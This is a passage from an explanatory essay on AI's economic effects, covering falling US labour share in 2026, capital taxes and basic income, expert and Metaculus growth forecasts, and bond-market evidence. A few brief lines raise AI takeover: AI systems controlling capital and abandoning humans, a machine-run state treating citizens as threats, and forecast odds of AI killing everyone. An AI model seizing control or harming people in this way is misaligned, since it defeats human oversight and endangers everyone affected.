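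People may also keep paying for human company and performance. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* makes this case against Trammell and Patel. Trammell accepts in Forethought that even a mild preference for human work could, in theory, be enough to keep people paying for it. If machines made everything else so plentiful that more of it was worth almost nothing, people would spend their extra money on concerts, and the labour share of income could approach 100%.

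Trammell doubts that this will happen, because inventors keep finding new things to sell. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and yurts and spend all their money on singers, but they bought cars and phones instead. Coca-Cola's original drink has likewise fallen from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth, although some people will always prefer it. Concerts also take time, which people could spend on machine-made entertainment. Wages in the whole American arts and recreation sector amount to less than 0.6% of GDP, so the sector would have to grow enormously to replace other jobs. Trammell's argument is persuasive about most goods, but less so about care and friendship, where the human being may be most of what people want.

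Today's owners might also not stay in charge. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists an implicit assumption that the world will continue to support humanity at all. If AI systems came to control the capital, rich families might get no more protection from their shares than poor families get from their jobs.

### American pay in 2026

Workers' share of income in the United States is already at a record low. Between July and September 2026, employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income as pay and benefits (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). On current figures, 2026 will be the first year since at least 1929 in which workers got less than half. A narrower measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell to 52.8% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter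 2026*, 2026). It was 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026).

Most of the fall in labor's share of US national income came too early for AI to have caused it. A Federal Reserve official said in a speech that the share began to drop in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Economists disagree about how much of the long decline reflects weaker bargaining power, older kinds of automation, or changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

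*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed, 2026) finds that labor's share of income had fallen 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level, on a path much like those after earlier recessions. As in previous cycles, the decline happened within industries rather than through a shift towards industries that employ few people. This doesn't rule out AI, which could also lower the share within industries, but the pattern doesn't require a new cause.

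Tariffs have distorted the recent figures too. Import duties count as part of the income that businesses generate, but the money goes to the government, so higher duties reduce workers' measured share of that income even if owners gain nothing. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), economist Joel Prakken excluded these and similar taxes from the calculation and found no fall in workers' share between the release of ChatGPT and early 2026.

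Prakken's data end in the first quarter, and the official index of the labour share fell almost 2% over the next two quarters, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). That is a large drop for six months, and nobody has yet explained it convincingly. Even if AI is responsible, it may not have replaced many workers, because very high profits at companies that sell chips and computing power would also lower the labour share. A larger fall in the industries that use AI most would be evidence of replacement if it began when they adopted AI and remained after adjustment for taxes.

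### Sharing the income

Trammell and Patel call for a steeply progressive, globally coordinated tax on capital. Without coordination, owners would put their new investment wherever taxes were lowest. At a return of 5% a year, an investor with equal holdings in two countries who put all profits into one would take over eight years to hold twice as much there as in the other. At a return of 100%, it would take less than a year. A country that refused to join could attract so much capital that it soon outgrew the countries trying to punish it.

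Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax could hurt workers, because savers who earn less would spend their money instead of investing it. With fewer machines, workers would produce less and their wages would fall. If the whole burden fell on wages, giving workers the revenue would at best return what they had lost. This is a serious problem while most people still have jobs. It matters less near full automation, when there are few wages left to lose, though the tax would still slow growth. Taxing large inheritances would probably discourage saving less, since about half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to spend. A tax on land and minerals wouldn't discourage investment, but it couldn't raise much more than the 5% or so of income that natural resources earn.

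Governments could own part of the capital instead. Norway's oil fund holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its own fund since 1982. In the tenfold economy above, a fund with a fifth of all capital could pay everyone $95,000 a year. But if the fund paid out everything it earned while private owners reinvested, and total capital doubled every ten years, its share would fall to a tenth after one decade and a twentieth after two. To keep its share, it would have to reinvest too. Public ownership also gives politicians power over the companies they are supposed to regulate. Bostrom suggested in 2025 that a few large, publicly traded companies, regulated like utilities, should develop frontier AI. This would let ordinary people invest, but it wouldn't help those with no savings.

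A basic income, an equal payment to everyone without conditions, would still need one of these sources to fund it. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would now cost about a tenth of GDP. In an economy ten times as large, it would cost only 1%, but $12,000 would be a tiny fraction of the average income, so the payment would have to rise with output to keep up.

People often object that recipients of a basic income would stop working. In a large American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group who got $50 a month. That is a drawback today, but it would hardly matter once machines did the work. Improvements in mental health in the same trial faded after the first year, so money alone may not solve Bostrom's problem.

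The more lasting objection is that people who live on a payment depend on whoever controls it. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get easier as long as democracy survives, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. They accept that a ruling group with a robot army could rule without popular support. But they suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because they could cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. A commenter on their essay replies that a state run by machines would have little to fear from a virus and good reason to treat its citizens as a threat. The commenter's argument is stronger. A right to income is probably safer if people win it while employers and governments still need them, though that is also when Albrecht's objection to taxing capital is strongest.

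## What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a detailed survey of forecasts for the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Philip Trammell, who doubts that wages will hold up once machines can run without workers, helped run the survey. For dates as late as 2122, the main source is Metaculus, a website where volunteers and some paid professionals make forecasts. Most of these forecasters expect AI to become very capable, but the economists among them expect it to speed up growth only a little.

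### Forecasts for 2030 and 2050

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covers 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Answering took about eight hours on average. Everyone first gave odds on three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

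- In the slow scenario, AI is a good assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all programming jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

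An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but people do not have to be using it widely yet. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows the median forecasts for average GDP growth over the five years before each date.

| | Moderate or rapid AI by 2030 | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Growth to 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
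|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is close to the current rate but higher than most other forecasts. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison put growth to 2030 at 1.9% to 2.1%. The two that reach 2050 give 1.3% and 1.6%, because the American workforce is ageing and will hardly grow. The economists therefore expect AI to help. They think growth in total factor productivity will rise from about 1% a year to 1.5%, roughly the same increase as in the computer boom of the late 1990s.

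If AI progress is rapid, the economists expect the economy in 2050 to be 25% larger than in their main forecast. They don't expect more because electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, power stations and chip factories are slow to build, and they think an ageing population and trade wars will hold growth back.

These reasons fit the moderate scenario better than the rapid one. If machines can do most jobs as cheaply and reliably as people, including physical ones, few weak links remain. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about a 50% chance of growth above 30% once AI can do nearly all human work. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, the combined forecast gave only a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%. Some of the gap may be because respondents didn't take the scenario literally. Those who departed from its wording mostly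 assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. The survey website also displayed past growth prominently, which may have drawn answers towards it.

The economists are less optimistic about ordinary households than about the economy as a whole. They expect median household income, adjusted for inflation, to rise 16%, from $80,610 in 2023 to about $93,000 in 2050, while the economy grows about 85% between 2025 and 2050. If AI progress is rapid, they expect the economy to more than double by 2050, but median household income to be only 24% higher than in 2023. They also expect labour's share of income to fall from 55% to 50%, or to 45% with rapid progress, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Either they expect pay to become much more unequal, or they answered each question by extending its own trend without checking that the answers were consistent. They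 expect Americans to be no more satisfied with their lives in 2050 than now, and slightly less satisfied if AI progress is rapid.

The sample is also weaker than it sounds. The Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind the survey, calls the respondents "leading economists" in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists that the survey invited. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 (3%) finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Correcting for experience and region made little difference to the results, but no correction can account for any difference in opinion between those who answered and those who didn't.

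### What the experts disagree about

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the spread in all the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. About 84% of the spread came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth under the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

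The forecasts themselves show why that last figure is so small. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress less than 7%, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. The median forecast for growth to 2030 is 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. Moving 13 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid therefore raises expected growth by only

0.13 × (3.3% − 2.6%) ≈ 0.1 percentage points.

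By contrast, when economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

But the method counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, and the economists disagreed most about the odds of slow progress, with the middle half putting them between 17% and 60%. Moving that much probability between the two scenarios changes expected growth by about a quarter of a percentage point, while the middle half of overall forecasts spans one point. The result for 2030 probably still holds after correcting for this.

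The result for 2050 is less secure because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two economists could both assume slow progress until 2030 but disagree completely about AI progress in the 2040s, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics too.

Some separate evidence suggests that opinions about AI are only loosely linked to opinions about the economy. Members of another expert panel, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid AI progress was more likely than the economists did, but made similar economic forecasts. This suggests that further advances in AI may not settle the argument about growth, at least until their effects appear in the economic data.

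### The world in 2122

In late 2022, Metaculus asked forecasters to predict 30 measures of human progress for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. About 20 professionals, chosen from the most accurate 2% of the site's users, answered 20 of the questions and explained their reasoning. The public could answer all 30, and an average of 19 people answered each question.

The professionals expected most countries to be about as rich in 2122 as Scandinavia is now. Scandinavian incomes are three or four times the world average, so income per person would have to grow only 1.1% to 1.4% a year, which is slower than in recent decades. They also expected the price of most goods and services to be close to zero, which would fit a far richer world than that.

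Some forecasters expected much faster growth. Metaculus reports forecasts as high as 40% a year through 2122 and says this would make output per person 78,000 times as large. These two figures are inconsistent. At 40% a year, output per person would grow that much in about 33 years, and by about 400 trillion times in a century. Growing 78,000 times in a century would take about 12% a year. With either growth rate, the forecasts range from slower growth than today's to explosive growth.

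For poverty there is a clearer number. The professionals saw a 44% chance that fewer than 500 million people would live on $10 a day or less in 2122, after adjusting for prices. About 4.6 billion do now. But that question would be void if humanity died out or lost its developed economy. On a separate question, the forecasters gave a 16% chance that the population would fall below 500 million, so the chance of avoiding that and also nearly ending poverty is roughly

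0.84 × 0.44 ≈ 37%.

The 16% may include outcomes that are not catastrophes. The rules count only people who could have children with the humans of 2022, so a population that had merged with machines would count as extinct.

Several professionals forecast life expectancy in the G7 countries in 2100 by adding 10 to 25 years to the United Nations projection of around 90. Other Metaculus users seem to agree. In *When will any country have a life expectancy at birth* (2019), the median date for the first country to reach 100 is 2062, with a 35% chance that it happens after 2075. The leading countries are now at about 85, so reaching 100 by 2062 would require gains of more than four years per decade, about twice the recent rate. The median answer to *How old will the oldest living person be in 2100?*, a question from the user Cato, is 132, ten years above the record. That person would be 58 now.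 These forecasts are all well short of Amodei's 150-year average lifespan, but they assume that medicine learns to slow ageing.

The professionals expected energy in 2122 to be extremely cheap and available to everyone, with nuclear fusion as a major source. They were very unsure how much of it people would use. Their scenarios ranged from stagnation to the first parts of a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the sun.

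In 2018, before the current AI boom, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus made a more conventional forecast by combining a survey of experts with a statistical model. Their median forecast was that world income per person would grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At 2.1%, average income would be 6.5 times as high by 2100. Growth one standard deviation lower or higher would make it 2.4 or 17 times as high, so even without explosive growth, the economists thought it quite possible to be wrong by a factor of two or three.

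### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

The forecasts for 2023 and 2025 can already be checked. The professionals expected rockets to carry 3,000 objects into space in 2023, and the total was about 2,900. The table shows the median professional forecast for 2025, the public forecast (which Metaculus weights by each person's past accuracy) and the outcome.

| | Professionals | Public | Outcome |
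|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 8.18 billion | 8.21 billion | about 8.2 billion |
| Objects launched into space | 4,300 | 4,000 | about 4,500 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions (tonnes) | 38.1 billion | 36.2 billion | about 38.1 billion |
| Share of people living where same-sex marriage is legal | 18% | 16% | about 20% |
| Fastest supercomputer (operations per second) | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
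| People living in liberal democracies | 1.0 billion | 1.1 billion | about 0.6 billion |
| Largest AI training run (operations) | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

The professionals did better than the public on most of these, and very well on emissions. But they succeeded mostly on measures that change slowly or were following a clear trend, and official projections of those measures were already good. The forecast for liberal democracies failed largely because V-Dem, the research institute that classifies countries, stopped counting the United States as one, which no trend in the data would have predicted.

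The largest error was about AI. The biggest training run used about 17 times as much computing as the professionals expected and nearly 8 times as much as the public expected. They made these forecasts around the time ChatGPT came out and expected computing to double about every ten months, but within three years their forecasts were too low by more than a factor of ten. They also expected many rich countries to have a recession in 2023, which most avoided.

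### Odds for the five worlds

Metaculus users have put odds on Aaronson and Barak's five possible futures of AI. By October 2025, 245 forecasters on *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) had put Futurama at 30%, AI-Dystopia at 26% and Singularia at 18%. That left about 26% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse, in which AI kills everyone. In July, those two were at 12% and 17%.

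The forecasters were fairly confident that AI wouldn't fizzle but very unsure whether the result would be good. If AI transforms the economy and civilisation carries on, they gave Futurama a 53% chance and AI-Dystopia 47%.

These odds are weak evidence, because the question stays open until January 2050. Metaculus forecasters earn points instead of money, and few people will work hard for points they may receive in 24 years. If Paperclipalypse happened, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts. Deciding whether the outcome was Futurama or AI-Dystopia would also take judgment.

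A real-money market would have trouble too. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if Futurama happens costs 20 cents, and a trader is sure the true chance is 30%. Buying it gives an expected gain of 50% over 24 years, or 1.7% a year. A government bond paying 4% a year would turn the same 20 cents into 51 cents over that time, so the trader would buy the bond and leave the contract's price uncorrected.

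The site's direct forecasts of growth are much higher than the economists'. Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020) has a median of $348 trillion in 2020 dollars, which would require growth of 5.4% a year from about $85 trillion in 2020. The middle half of the forecast runs from 3% a year, which is ordinary growth, to 10%. In Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 10%?* (2020), the median date is 2072, but forecasters see a 34% chance that it won't happen before 2171.

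On Metaculus, 25 forecasters gave a median of 9.3% for the world's real average annual GDP growth five years after AGI. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, AI specialists expected US growth of 5.3% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and economists expected 3.5%. These forecasts aren't directly comparable, because they cover different economies and AGI may be more advanced than the AI in the rapid scenario. People who forecast AI on Metaculus in their spare time are also likely to be those who expect the most from it. But the gap is large. Over 25 years, an economy would grow to about 2.4 times its size at 3.5% a year, and to about 9 times at 9.3%.

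### What interest rates imply

Bond investors lose money if they are badly wrong about growth, so their behaviour may be better evidence than a survey. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023. (Halperin later worked on the survey with Karger.) People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. If enough of them expect it, lenders have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. In the standard model,

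real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption,

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Fear of extinction would also raise rates, since nobody needs savings if everyone is dead. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either Singularia or Paperclipalypse.

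Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real interest rates have tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. In early 2023 the American government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of about 1.5%. They concluded that investors didn't expect AI to transform the economy within that time, and that anyone who did could profit by betting on higher rates.

This is good evidence that investors weren't confident of explosive growth, but it can't rule out a moderate chance. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people will be so rich in 30 years that an extra dollar means almost nothing to them. A bond that pays out then is worth about 20% less today, which raises its annual interest rate by only about 0.7 percentage points. Even a 50% chance adds just 2.3 points.

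By late 2025 the 30-year real interest rate had risen to about 2.5%. If AI alone explained the extra percentage point, it would imply roughly a one-in-four chance of such wealth or of extinction. But central banks had also raised rates to fight inflation, and governments were borrowing heavily.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) looked more directly for AI's effect by studying bond markets around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term rates fell and stayed lower for weeks, when they should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth. In the standard economic model, this means investors became less confident of fast growth, less worried about extinction, or both. It is therefore hard to attribute the rise in rates since 2023 to AI. However, the study covers only a few releases, and rates could fall even after a good model's release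 if investors had expected a better one.

The argument also assumes that people who trade bonds expect to share in the gains. A saver who thinks AI will take their job and enrich someone else has a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. If most savers expect an economy like the one Trammell and Patel describe, rates could stay low until very fast growth begins.

### Can anyone forecast decades ahead?

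Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, another co-author of the survey, on questions that mostly resolved within about a year. Nobody has a comparable record over decades, because even two or three rounds of 25-year questions would take a whole career.

In his one long-range test, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997 for the chances of various political changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. He and his colleagues published the results in 2023. The specialists did better than the generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. So some forecasting skill can last for decades, at least on slow-moving questions where expertise already helps in the short run. A transformation of the economy by AI would not be slow-moving, and there are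 no past cases to learn from.

Forecasters have a poor recent record on AI, and nearly all their errors have been underestimates of its progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. AI researchers have also had to revise their forecasts quickly. In a 2022 survey, their median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was about 2060. A year later, in the survey of 2,778 researchers that Karger and colleagues cite, it was 2047.

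This record is a good reason to raise the 14% probability that economists gave to rapid progress. After the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of about a working week, which is already close to what the moderate scenario describes for programming, but the robots in the rapid scenario are much further away.

AI has improved much faster than forecasters expected since 2022, but this is a weaker reason to raise the growth forecasts, because American productivity has not grown faster than expected. The professional forecasters on Metaculus expected it to grow about 2.5% a year, and the latest figure is 2.1%. So far, people who underestimated AI have still forecast the economy reasonably well, though their forecasts would look just as accurate today even if growth were going to accelerate sharply later.
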